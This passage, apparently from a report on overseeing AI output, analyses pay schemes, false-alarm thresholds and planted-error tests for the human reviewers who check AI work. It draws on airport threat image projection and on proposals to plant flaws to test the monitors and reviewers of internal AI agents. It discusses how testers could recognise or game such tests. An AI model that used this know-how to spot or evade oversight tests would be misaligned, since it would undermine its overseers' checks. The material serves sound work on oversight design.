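where C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. Random checks don't avoid this limit. An employer who checks one output in a hundred and pays $40,000 if it is correct spends as much on average as one who pays $400 for every correct output.

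Theorem 3.2 covers any pay rule that depends only on which outputs turned out to be correct and never pays less when more of them are:

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ describes how much the reviewer values different amounts of money. The theorem includes bonuses for reaching an accuracy target and pay based on agreement with other reviewers. The minimum in this case grows much more slowly. If reviewers value each extra dollar equally and the error rate falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the minimum in Theorem 3.1 rises tenfold, while the one in Theorem 3.2 rises by about 37%. Both still grow without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

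The second result applies only when a single pay rule has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a much cheaper rule. At 1 error in 500, for example, it could pay about $488 for each batch of 500 outputs in which every output ends up correct. A reviewer who makes an effort of 0.8 has an 82% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 37% for one who makes no effort. That difference is enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the expected cost is about 80 cents per output. But the employer has to find out whether all 500 outputs were correct, which could mean repeating the whole review. Reviewers who learn that an error has got through also lose their financial incentive to check the rest of the batch.

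Neither theorem covers pay per error caught. A final output can be correct because the AI was right or because the reviewer fixed it, and under a rule based only on correct outputs, the reviewer earns the same either way. An employer pays a bonus for catches only when the reviewer fixed something. In the simple model this bonus also has to be $400, but the employer pays it for fewer than 2 outputs in 1,000. A bonus for catching planted errors avoids the paradox in a similar way, and has the further advantage that the employer decides how often an error appears.

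The table compares pay rules that all lead the reviewer in the simple model to choose an effort of 0.8.

| Pay rule | Expected cost per output |
|---|---|
| $400 per correct output | $399.84 |
| $488 per batch of 500 with every output correct | $0.80 |
| $400 per error caught | $0.64 |
| 48 cents per output, less $400 per missed error | $0.32 |

So the paradox is a strong argument against paying for each correct output, but it doesn't prove that careful checking is unaffordable. The model also leaves out false alarms, which makes both the catch bonus and the fine look safer than they are.

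### Why large fines are seldom practical

The fine in the last row is the cheapest option, but the two theorems exclude it because they assume that pay can't be negative. The fine works because the reviewer loses money only when an error gets through, so the employer doesn't have to pay for the AI's accuracy. The 48 cents covers the 32 cents of effort and an average of 16 cents in fines.

The arrangement is much less attractive for the reviewer. A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day at 48 cents each earns $96, so one missed error costs more than four days' pay. Even a reviewer who makes the full effort of 0.8 misses about 20 errors a year and loses $8,000 of a $24,000 wage.

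That calculation also assumes the employer discovers every missed error. If it discovers only one in ten, the fine has to be $4,000, or about two months' pay, to have the same effect. Many reviewers couldn't pay that, and a fine someone can't pay deters them no more than the largest fine they can pay. Economists call this constraint limited liability. Employment law in many countries also restricts what an employer can deduct from wages. More frequent inspection would allow smaller fines, but inspection costs money.

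Large fines can drive away the people an employer most wants. A careful applicant knows that honest misses are unavoidable and may choose a job where they don't cost money. Prospect theory, an influential account of how people make risky choices, holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give very small probabilities too much weight (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). This suggests that the fines would feel even worse than the averages imply. A smaller fine might therefore motivate people more than the model predicts, but it could also frighten them into rejecting good outputs.

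An employer can imitate a modest fine by holding back part of the pay as a bonus and reducing the bonus for each missed error. This avoids negative pay, but the incentive ends when the bonus runs out.

### How pay changes the response threshold

Someone who reads every output still has to decide how much doubt justifies an objection, and pay affects this as well.

Let G be what the reviewer gains by objecting to a wrong output instead of approving it, and A what the reviewer loses by objecting to a correct one. For the imaginary team, the formula for β*, the strength of evidence that justifies an objection, becomes

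β* = 499 × A/G.

A reviewer therefore weighs both kinds of evidence evenly only when a missed error costs 499 times as much as a false alarm.

Paying reviewers for each right decision makes G and A equal. The careful reviewer could then earn the most by catching about 23 errors a year instead of 70 and raising about 8 false alarms instead of 499, so the scheme would pay a capable reviewer to let through most of the errors they could have caught. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* makes the same distinction in general terms, deriving one threshold that maximizes accuracy and another that maximizes reward.

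A bonus for catches with no charge for false alarms makes A zero, so the reviewer earns the most by rejecting everything. Combining the bonus with a charge lets the employer control the threshold. The table shows where the careful reviewer would set it, assuming sensitivity stays the same and the reviewer cares only about the money.

| Bonus per catch for every $1 charged per false alarm | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms a year |
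|---|---|---|
| $1 | 23 | 8 |
| $38 | 70 | about 500 |
| $100 | 81 | about 1,200 |
| $499 | 92 | about 3,800 |

If reviewers earn $38 for each catch and lose $1 for each false alarm, the careful reviewer gains about $2,160 a year. A reviewer who approves everything gains nothing, and one who rejects everything loses $46,100. Unlike the five schemes in the first table, this one pays the careful reviewer more than the other two.

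The ratio of the reward for a catch to the penalty for a false alarm has an upper limit. If 1 output in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who rejects everything unread makes, on average, one catch for every 499 false alarms. That reviewer breaks even at $499 to $1 and profits at any higher ratio. The limit falls as the error rate rises, so an employer has to review the ratio when the AI changes. At $38 to $1, rejecting everything unread becomes profitable once more than 1 output in 39 is wrong.

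Within that limit, the employer should base the ratio on its own losses. If a missed error costs it 100 times as much as a false alarm, weighting the two in the same proportion in reviewers' pay leads them to make the trade-off the employer would make. Arguments with the teams whose work they reject may already discourage reviewers from raising false alarms, in which case the charge for a false alarm can be smaller.

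Reviewers probably won't respond as precisely as the formula suggests. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, which analyses monkeys' choices, describes reward as shifting the threshold towards the better-rewarded response. But in the search experiments by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, prevalence had a stronger effect than reward, and offering higher rewards for rarer targets only weakened the effect of prevalence. Shifting the threshold also makes people readier to object without making them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. They need to read more carefully or know more about the subject to get better at that.

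### Bonuses for independent judgement

An employer could also pay people for working out the answer themselves instead of accepting the AI's. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a rule for when accepting AI advice is rational. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right without it. The person earns γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost λ to solve the problem alone. Someone who cares only about these payoffs accepts the advice if

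P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 1 penny. Thinking is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one sixth (about 17 percentage points). A person who would be right 80% of the time by thinking should instead accept advice from an AI that is right only 64% of the time. Accepting too much advice can therefore be a sensible response to the pay, even for people who know exactly how accurate the AI is.

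Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for solving a problem independently and correctly. The distortion disappears when θ = λ/P_H, which is 1.25 pence in this example. In practice, an employer would have to estimate the effort cost and the person's accuracy, and both vary between people and tasks.

They tested the idea on 180 online participants, 60 in each group. Participants had up to five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to accept the answer or to solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for each image they solved correctly themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, but their bonus for solving an image themselves was 6 pence and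 applied only when the AI was unsure. Each arrangement could pay at most £1.80.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but the fixed bonus did not make them more accurate. Some participants admitted choosing to solve images when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. The 45.4% is probably an overestimate of this copying, because it also includes people who solved an image honestly and reached the same answer. That would happen more often in a group that solved more images.

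The targeted bonus seems to have directed effort to where it was more useful. On images where people tended to do better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% with the targeted bonus, compared with 49.9% without a bonus and 48.2% with the fixed bonus. But participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. They became less willing to accept the AI's answer even where it was usually better than theirs, although their accuracy on those images rose.

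The effect on acceptance is large enough to be convincing, but the effect on accuracy is not. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test on that difference would give a value of about 0.5, and statistical significance usually requires about 2. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, from a test that gives more weight to participants whose results are more precise. Weighting can make a comparison more sensitive, but a tenfold increase is hard to believe. By the same rough calculation, the larger gain on images where people beat the AI would not be significant either.

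The task also differed from reviewing in ways that matter for pay. It lasted five minutes, so participants had little time to discover tricks or lose interest in the bonus. People tended to do better than the AI on a third of the images, whereas a reviewer may see one serious error in two days. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly people adapt to a bonus than of how the bonus would affect them over several months.

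A bonus for independent work would be harder to exploit if reviewers had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. They could no longer copy it, and the employer would learn how often they reach the right answer alone. Producing an answer takes much longer than checking finished work, so this method suits a small share of high-risk outputs better than a whole queue.

### When AI makes careless work easier

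A reviewer can paste a report into a chatbot, ask whether it contains mistakes and pass on the answer. This takes a few seconds and may look like a proper review.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model the effect of such tools on wages. A worker chooses between high effort, which costs c_H and always produces a good result, and low effort, which costs c_L and produces one with probability q. The employer sees only the result and can't impose a negative wage. To make high effort worthwhile, it has to pay at least

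(c_H − c_L) ÷ (1 − q)

for a good result. What matters is the difference between the two costs. If AI makes careless work much easier and careful work only slightly easier, the difference grows, and the employer has to pay more for careful work even though that work has become easier.

Suppose careful work costs the worker 10 and careless work costs 4. Careless work succeeds half the time, and success is worth 20 to the employer. The wage needed to get careful work is then (10 − 4) ÷ 0.5 = 12. AI reduces the costs to 9 and 1, which raises that wage to 16. If the worker could gain 1.5 elsewhere, the employer now does better to pay 2.5 and accept careless work. Compared with before AI, the employer's profit falls from 8 to 7.5 and the worker's gain falls from 2 to 1.5. The employer might like to ban AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that workers can use ordinary chatbots unnoticed.

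The same formula produces a version of the contracting paradox. If careless reviewers approve everything, q for the imaginary team is 0.998, and dividing by 1 − q multiplies the difference in effort costs by 500.

Fahn and colleagues have not tested the model on people who check AI work. Its central assumption, that AI reduces the cost of careless work more than that of careful work, comes from studies in which AI tools helped people reach an acceptable standard in jobs such as writing and customer support. A tool made for reviewers could instead reduce the cost of careful work more. If it linked every claim in a report to the passage that supports it, it might reduce the cost of careful work in the example from 10 to 6 and leave careless work at 4. The employer could then get careful work by paying 7.5, the least that would stop the worker from leaving. Spending on such a tool could improve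 checking more than a larger bonus would.

### A pay plan for the imaginary team

Under the revised schedule, each reviewer reads 10,000 high-risk outputs a year, which contain about 160 serious errors, and 5,000 from the random sample, which contain about two. Most of the pay should be an hourly wage that doesn't depend on the number of outputs read, so that reviewers don't have to hurry or worry that they won't be able to pay the rent if they miss an error in good faith.

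The employer could pay a bonus of $50 for each confirmed catch on the high-risk outputs, the amount that the simple effort model gives for an error rate of 1.6%. If a missed error costs the employer 38 times as much as a false alarm, the charge for a false alarm should be about $1.30. The employer would deduct this charge only from the bonus, which could not fall below zero. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct outputs would earn about $5,470 a year on top of the wage. Someone who approved or rejected everything unread would earn no bonus.

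Two people read each high-risk output, and if both catch an error, each should receive the full bonus. If they had to split it, each would earn less whenever the other caught the same error.

Somebody also has to decide which objections are right. At those rates, the team would raise about 17 objections a day to high-risk outputs, which one or two experienced people could probably handle. These people should not belong to the group that built the AI or pay the bonuses from their own budget, since either would give them a reason to reject valid objections. A written definition of a serious error would limit arguments and make it harder for reviewers to earn money from trivial faults.

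The bonus would add little incentive to review the random sample carefully. With about two errors a year in 5,000 outputs, a $50 bonus adds 2 cents to the expected value of reading each one. A bonus of about $1,800 per catch would be needed to produce an effort of 0.8 on this sample under the simple model, and a reviewer might wait months for a chance to earn it.

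## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Each reviewer encounters about two serious errors a year in the random sample. That is too few to base rewards on and far too few to measure a reviewer's performance. The employer can add planted errors, which are known errors put into the normal flow of work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. US rules also require clinical laboratories to test samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory doesn't.

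In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose similar tests for AI developers. A company would plant flaws among the work of its internal agents and report what share got past both its automated monitors and its human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already planted failures to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they report that no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. The closest test is Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study could measure the group's performance but not any individual's.

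The employer would also learn little about the human reviewers from a combined score. If a monitor reads everything first, a flaw it misses may never reach a person. To measure the reviewers, the employer has to put errors directly into their queue.

### How airports project false threats

Threat image projection adds X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the images of passengers' real bags. The system selects between 1% and 4% of bags and inserts an item from a library at a random position in each bag's image. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, the bag goes for a manual search or a test for traces of explosive.

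*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages screeners get when they catch a projected item, fail to respond to one in time, or raise an alarm on a bag without a projection. It describes no message for correctly clearing a harmless bag. Leaving that message out is probably an advantage, because people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing tend to demand more evidence before they report something.

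The system also records every result and calculates the screener's hit rate, which is the share of projected items caught. At many airports, European rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they inspect bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The projections make threats less rare, which should reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. They also give screeners feedback that they almost never get from real threats.

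### How many tests a score needs

A hit rate from a handful of tests depends heavily on luck and on the difficulty of the images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined how many tests are needed for a reliable measure. They analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them this way.

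The researchers measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. At 0.7, 30% of the variation is error. They estimated it by splitting each screener's tests into two halves and checking how closely the two scores agreed across the group. Reliability grew with the number of tests almost exactly as a standard formula predicts:

R_k = kR ÷ [1 + (k − 1)R],

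where R is the present reliability and R_k is the reliability with k times as many tests. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 tests give about 0.82. The table shows how many tests each screener needed.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The usual advice is that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The often-quoted 100 tests are therefore enough to justify talking to a reviewer about their results, but not firing the reviewer.

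The numbers grew because the tests became too easy. As the average hit rate approached and then passed 90%, the screeners' scores bunched together near the top, making it harder to tell who was better. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. They can't tell whether the screeners had become more skilful or had just got used to the images.

These numbers are only a rough guide for AI review, because reliability depends on how much the people in a group differ. If some reviewers read everything and others read nothing, it will take far fewer than 100 tests to tell them apart.

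### Whether the scores predict real detection

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a talent for spotting fake images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' projection scores.

Screeners with better scores also found more of the real items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. If an average screener had a 79% chance of passing, a screener one standard deviation above average would have about an 85% chance. The relationship is useful but far from exact, and screeners averaged only about 2.5 covert tests each. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

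Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. A planted-error score is better evidence of which reviewers are more careful, or of whether a team is improving, than of how many real errors get through.

One likely reason is that some projections look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The ratings indicated that 24% of the images had visible faults, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The figure was 8% for items projected onto bags and 65% for items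 projected onto loose belongings in a tray.

The screeners had spent an hour learning about these faults and could look at each image for as long as they liked. When asked simply whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14%. A busy screener who looks for a few seconds may therefore notice well under a third.

A hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so it can't separate a reviewer's ability to find errors from their readiness to object, as Buser notes in her thesis. Airports struggle to correct for this because many of the bags that screeners reject contain no weapon but break some other rule, such as the limit on liquids. The imaginary team can correct for it more easily, because someone already decides whether each objection is right.

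### A bonus for planted errors

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li propose paying reviewers based on planted errors, which they call sentinels, to avoid the rising cost of paying for accuracy as an AI improves.

Suppose an employer plants errors in a share r of outputs and pays a bonus b for each one that the reviewer catches. As in the simple effort model, an effort of e costs the reviewer e²/2 and catches a share e of the errors. On each output, the reviewer can expect to gain

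r × b × e − e²/2.

The reviewer again stops where a little more effort would cost as much as it earns:

e = rb.

The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in this formula. It also drops out of the general version,

r × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ is the value the reviewer places on the bonus, q is the chance of catching an error and c is the cost of effort. The marks on q and c mean the change that comes from a little more effort.

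To get an effort of 0.8 with errors planted in 2% of outputs, the employer has to offer $40 per catch (0.8 ÷ 0.02). It pays that bonus on 1.6% of outputs, so the expected cost is 64 cents per output.

A $400 bonus for each real error caught costs the same in total as a $40 bonus for each planted error caught. But if the AI improves to 1 error in 5,000, the real-error bonus has to rise to $4,000, and the reviewer will earn it only about eight times a year. The planted-error bonus stays at $40, and the reviewer earns it about three times a day. With planted errors, the employer also knows the right answer in advance, so it can pay without waiting for an error to cause trouble.

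Yin, Su and Li pay the bonus only for catching planted errors. Paying the same amount for catching a confirmed real error would be safer, because otherwise reviewers will earn nothing for the catches that matter most. This would add little to the cost while real errors are rare.

Their proof assumes that reviewers know the planting rate and the bonus, and respond to money as the model predicts. Their experiments don't test that assumption, because they simulated the people who labelled the data. The data itself was real, and came from an opinion survey, a protein study and an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They compared how precisely different methods could estimate a quantity, such as approval of a candidate's message, on the same budget. Their method matched the precision of the other methods for about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

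The method still did better when the simulated workers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly to money as the employer had assumed. This suggests that an employer doesn't need to estimate that response exactly. Because the workers were simulated, the result doesn't show how a person who has read outputs for six months would react to a $40 bonus.

Evidence that planted errors make people more careful on the job is also limited. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) states that projection improves screeners' vigilance, citing earlier work. In laboratory searches, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. The rise in hit rates at the European airport fits the claim that projection improves vigilance, but the study had no comparison group without projections. The evidence is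 therefore stronger for using planted errors to measure care than for using them to increase it.

### Choosing a planting rate

The table shows what different planting rates would mean for a member of the imaginary team who reads 200 outputs a day. The expected bonus is 64 cents per output in every row.

| Planting rate | Planted errors a day | Bonus per catch | Working days to reach 100 tests | Share of all errors seen that are planted |
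|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | $160 | 100 | 72% |
| 1% | 2 | $80 | 50 | 83% |
| 2% | 4 | $40 | 25 | 91% |
| 4% | 8 | $20 | 12.5 | 95% |

A rate of 2% is a reasonable compromise. It gives 100 tests in 25 working days and takes about ten minutes of a reviewer's day. A lower rate produces scores too slowly to be very useful, while a higher one needs a larger stock of errors and makes reviewers more likely to assume that any error they find is a test.

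*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for online labelling, where workers sort or rate data for pay. The number of test questions should be about the square root of the number of items a worker completes. A reviewer completes 5,000 outputs in 25 days, so the rule gives about 71 tests, close to the 100 that a 2% rate provides.

Even 100 tests leave a wide margin. For a score s from n tests, the usual 95% margin is

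1.96 × √[s(1 − s) ÷ n].

A score of 80% from 100 tests has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the reviewer's true rate could easily be 73% or 87%. Halving that margin takes 400 tests, or 100 working days. With the airport's average figures, the team would need about 54 days of tests for a reliability of 0.8 and 120 days for 0.9. The employer could look at team averages every month but judge individuals only every six months.

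A bonus for each catch is less sensitive to this uncertainty, because luck tends to even out over many planted errors. Over a year, a reviewer who catches 80% of 1,000 planted errors would earn about $32,000 in bonuses, and would rarely earn more than $1,000 above or below that. The amount depends on the simple model's assumption about how much pay a reviewer needs to make the effort worthwhile. An employer should start with a much smaller bonus and see how the detection rate changes.

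Another problem with a bonus for reaching a pass mark is that more tests make a careful worker more certain of passing, so the worker can save effort by aiming closer to the mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of tests, n, grew. When workers adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Payment per catch gives reviewers no pass mark to aim for.

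#### False alarms with planted errors

Planting errors also changes how readily a reviewer should object. The bonus still needs a charge for false alarms, but the old ratio of $38 per catch to $1 per false alarm no longer works, because it suited a queue in which 0.2% of outputs were wrong. With planted errors, about 2.2% are wrong.

At the old ratio of bonus to charge, the careful reviewer would now earn the most by catching about 91% of errors and raising about 3,400 false alarms a year instead of 500. To keep the earlier threshold, the ratio has to fall to about 3.4 to 1, or a charge of about $12 with a $40 bonus. An employer who adds planted errors without changing the pay scheme could overwhelm the people who decide on objections with false alarms.

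#### The random sample

Under the revised schedule, each reviewer reads only 60 outputs a day, 20 of them from the random sample. The employer could plant one error a day in that sample, a rate of 5%, and pay $16 for each catch. A reviewer whose effort was 0.8 would then earn about $3,200 a year in about 200 payments. The $1,800 bonus for real errors would have the same expected cost. The risky outputs need fewer planted errors because they already contain about 160 real ones per reviewer, but a few would help the employer estimate what share of errors reviewers catch.

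### Building a stock of believable errors

At 2%, each reviewer sees 1,000 planted errors a year. The team of 20 would need 20,000 of them if each error were used only once. Showing each error once to every reviewer reduces that to 1,000, provided reviewers don't discuss them.

Yin, Su and Li suggest two sources of planted errors. One is the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural because the AI really made them. The team catches about 1,400 real errors a year if its detection rate is 70%, so it would soon have a large supply. But the supply would leave out errors that everyone missed, unless they came to light later, so a score based on past catches will probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors. Reviewers may also recognise an old mistake because it came from an earlier model with a different style.

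The other source is a correct output that somebody has altered, for example by changing a date or reversing a condition. This method can produce errors on demand, but crude changes are easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes this problem in a test of AI reviewers. The test used a list of 62 kinds of error found in psychology research to create 100 errors, with ten inserted into each paper. The first versions were so basic that the AI models quickly caught them. Making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would notice that something important was missing. A planted error for the imaginary team might likewise be a summary that leaves out the one warning in its source.

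X-ray engineers have had to solve similar problems. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes researchers who matched the noise and distortion of a projected item to the rest of the image, so that a difference in texture wouldn't give it away. For three-dimensional scanners, *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* proposes finding the empty spaces in a bag before inserting an item. The equivalent for text or code is to match the original's formatting and vocabulary and put the error somewhere the AI could plausibly go wrong.

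In paid labelling, companies hide "gold" questions with known answers among ordinary ones, and these tests seem to identify careful workers better when they are realistic. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds on 90 people who were comparing AI answers. One kind looked like any other question, while the other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared how accurately people answered ordinary questions if they got all the test questions right and if they got at least one wrong. The gap was larger with the realistic tests. The comparison doesn't show that either kind made anyone more careful.

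Liu and colleagues also require test questions to have clear answers, because a careful worker may still disagree about a matter of taste. They used a model to predict which answers people would prefer, and selected questions where its predictions were very confident. On most of the data sets they tried, the most confident tenth of predictions agreed with people more than 90% of the time. These questions are probably easier than average. For serious errors in AI output, it would be better to have two experts agree that an item is wrong and write down why, because the test could then include errors that are hard to find but indisputable once found.

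### Keeping the tests safe and fair

A planted error that reaches real use is worse than no test. Each planted item should therefore carry a label that reviewers can't see, and the release software should block any item with that label, whatever the reviewer decides. If the planted item is an altered real output, the original still needs its own review. If it is an agent's action, the command must be unable to run, as in Anthropic's experiment.

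Planted items can also do damage after the test. Anyone who counts errors in the random sample to measure how well the software sorts outputs must exclude them, and so must anyone who collects AI output as training data. Any corrections reviewers write for planted items shouldn't go to the customer whose document was used to make the test.

The employer should tell reviewers that tests exist, roughly how often they appear and what the scores affect. This is partly for fairness and partly because the bonus only works if reviewers know that the next output could be a test. Secret tests can still measure reviewers' performance, but they can't motivate reviewers and may cause resentment when reviewers find out.

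Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a serious problem for an annual exercise that reviewers expect. It matters less if any output could be a test, because reviewers then take the same extra care with real outputs.

The employer also needs to keep replacing the planted errors. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, but each of its two libraries held only about 1,000 images, showing some 250 objects from four angles each. The average screener had about 345 tests in six months and so would have seen many objects repeatedly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that workers in online labelling have flagged repeated gold questions. A reviewer who remembers a summary with a planted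 error can flag it without reading it again, so each person should see each error only once. The employer should retire an error for everyone if its detection rate suddenly jumps.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

Suppose reviewers can recognise a third of the planted errors at a glance. They will catch these without effort and know that any other output is less likely to be a test. If 2% of all outputs contain a planted error, the chance that one of these remaining outputs contains one is about 1.3%. With a $40 bonus, the effort worth making on it falls from 0.8 to about 0.54.

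The employer would see a score of about 69%, because the easy third raises the average, but the reviewer would catch only about 54% of real errors. If every planted error were recognisable, the score would be 100% and the bonus would give the reviewer no reason to read anything else.

Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the same concern about screeners, who might look for faults in the projection instead of searching for weapons. In AI review, an old date, an unusual file name or a delay in loading could reveal that an error was planted. The employer can check for such signs by giving a few people a mixture of planted and real errors and asking which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors need to be made harder to tell from real ones.

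Yin, Su and Li point out that it matters less if reviewers can tell an error was planted when finding it takes much more work than fixing it. A planted mistake on the ninth page of a report may look artificial, but the reviewer still has to read nine pages to find it.

### When reviewers take a real error for a test

With a 2% planting rate, ten of every eleven errors that a reviewer finds are planted. A reviewer who sees an agent copying passwords could reasonably think it is probably another test. This does no harm if the reviewer only needs to click "reject". But if the reviewer should also stop the agent, call the security team or check what else it has done, a few minutes of disbelief could be harmful.

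The airport system reduces this risk by telling screeners at once whether they have found a projection. An AI review system could do the same and add a clear instruction when the error is real. The message has to come after the reviewer commits to an objection, or reviewers could use it to learn which outputs are tests.

Immediate feedback creates two risks. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected item. Similarly, a reviewer who objects to an output and learns that it isn't a test may start to doubt the objection. The other risk is that a reviewer who has just caught a planted error may relax and skim the original output. Airports address this by making screeners inspect the bag again without the projection, and reviewers should likewise inspect the output again without the planted error.

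Buser and colleagues also argue that airports should keep their covert tests. A projection tests only whether the screener notices an image on the screen, while a covert test, in which a person carries a real object, also tests the manual search that follows. An AI team could do the equivalent by occasionally running a drill on an isolated copy of a live system, with a planted error that calls for the full response. The drill would show whether a reviewer's alarm reaches someone who can act on it.

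### Errors nobody thought to plant

Reviewers learn what to look for from the errors they find, and nearly all of those will be planted. If the planted errors are mostly wrong numbers and invented citations, reviewers will get better at finding those. They may get worse at noticing other errors, since people looking for several kinds of error tend to favour the common ones.

Suppose the planted errors cover the kinds that make up 60% of the AI's real errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors of those kinds and 30% of the others would score 80% on the planted errors but catch only 60% of the real ones. A new version of the AI that makes new kinds of mistakes can suddenly widen this gap without changing the score.

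A single score can hide large differences in how well people find even familiar kinds of error. In the airport's covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun, after allowing for the difficulty of the test. The employer should therefore keep a separate team score for each kind of error and plant more of the kinds that people miss. Each reviewer would get too few tests of each kind for individual scores by kind to mean much.

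It also helps to have people outside the team invent some of the errors. Testers who have spent weeks trying to make the AI misbehave may know of failures that the reviewers have never seen. The employer could reserve a few of these kinds of failure for occasional use and compare reviewers' scores on them with their usual scores. Planted errors can't cover kinds that nobody has imagined, so the only way to find out whether reviewers are missing those is to recheck their real decisions.

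## Re-checking real decisions to keep reviewers honest

A re-check, in which a second person examines an output that a reviewer has approved, can find mistakes of any kind, including those nobody thought to plant as a test. It also gives the reviewer a reason to read each output, since a re-check might expose skipped work. But that reason is weak, because nearly all the outputs a lazy reviewer skips are correct, and re-checking those finds no mistake.

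### The inspection problem

A reviewer who cares only about money and effort will skip an output when

effort saved > chance of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose the imaginary team's employer re-checks 2% of approvals, and the re-check always finds an error if there is one. A reviewer who skips an output is caught only if the output is wrong (1 in 500) and is re-checked (1 in 50). The chance of both is 1 in 25,000, so to deter skipping, the penalty has to be 25,000 times the value of the effort saved. If the effort of a careful reading is worth 32 cents to the reviewer, as in the simple effort model, the penalty is $8,000, or ten weeks' pay at $20 an hour.

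Even that penalty is too low, because the careful reviewer misses 30% of errors. Reading therefore removes only 70% of the risk, and the penalty has to rise to about $11,400. This reviewer misses 30 errors a year, of which the re-checks would find an average of 0.6, so honest misses would cost the reviewer about $6,900 a year. Someone who approved all 50,000 outputs unread would still have about a 14% chance of getting through the year without the re-checks finding an error.

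Re-checking more outputs has a limited effect, because even if the employer re-checked every approval, skipping an output would get the reviewer in trouble only once in 500 times. The table compares some alternatives, leaving out errors that reviewers miss despite checking.

| Method | Chance that a skipped output gets the reviewer caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check 2% of approvals | 1 in 25,000 | $8,000 |
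| Re-check every approval | 1 in 500 | $160 |
| Re-check 20% of the riskiest tenth | 1 in 313 | $100 |
| Re-check the reasoning behind 2% of approvals | 1 in 100 | $32 |
| Plant errors in 2% of outputs | 1 in 50 | $16 |

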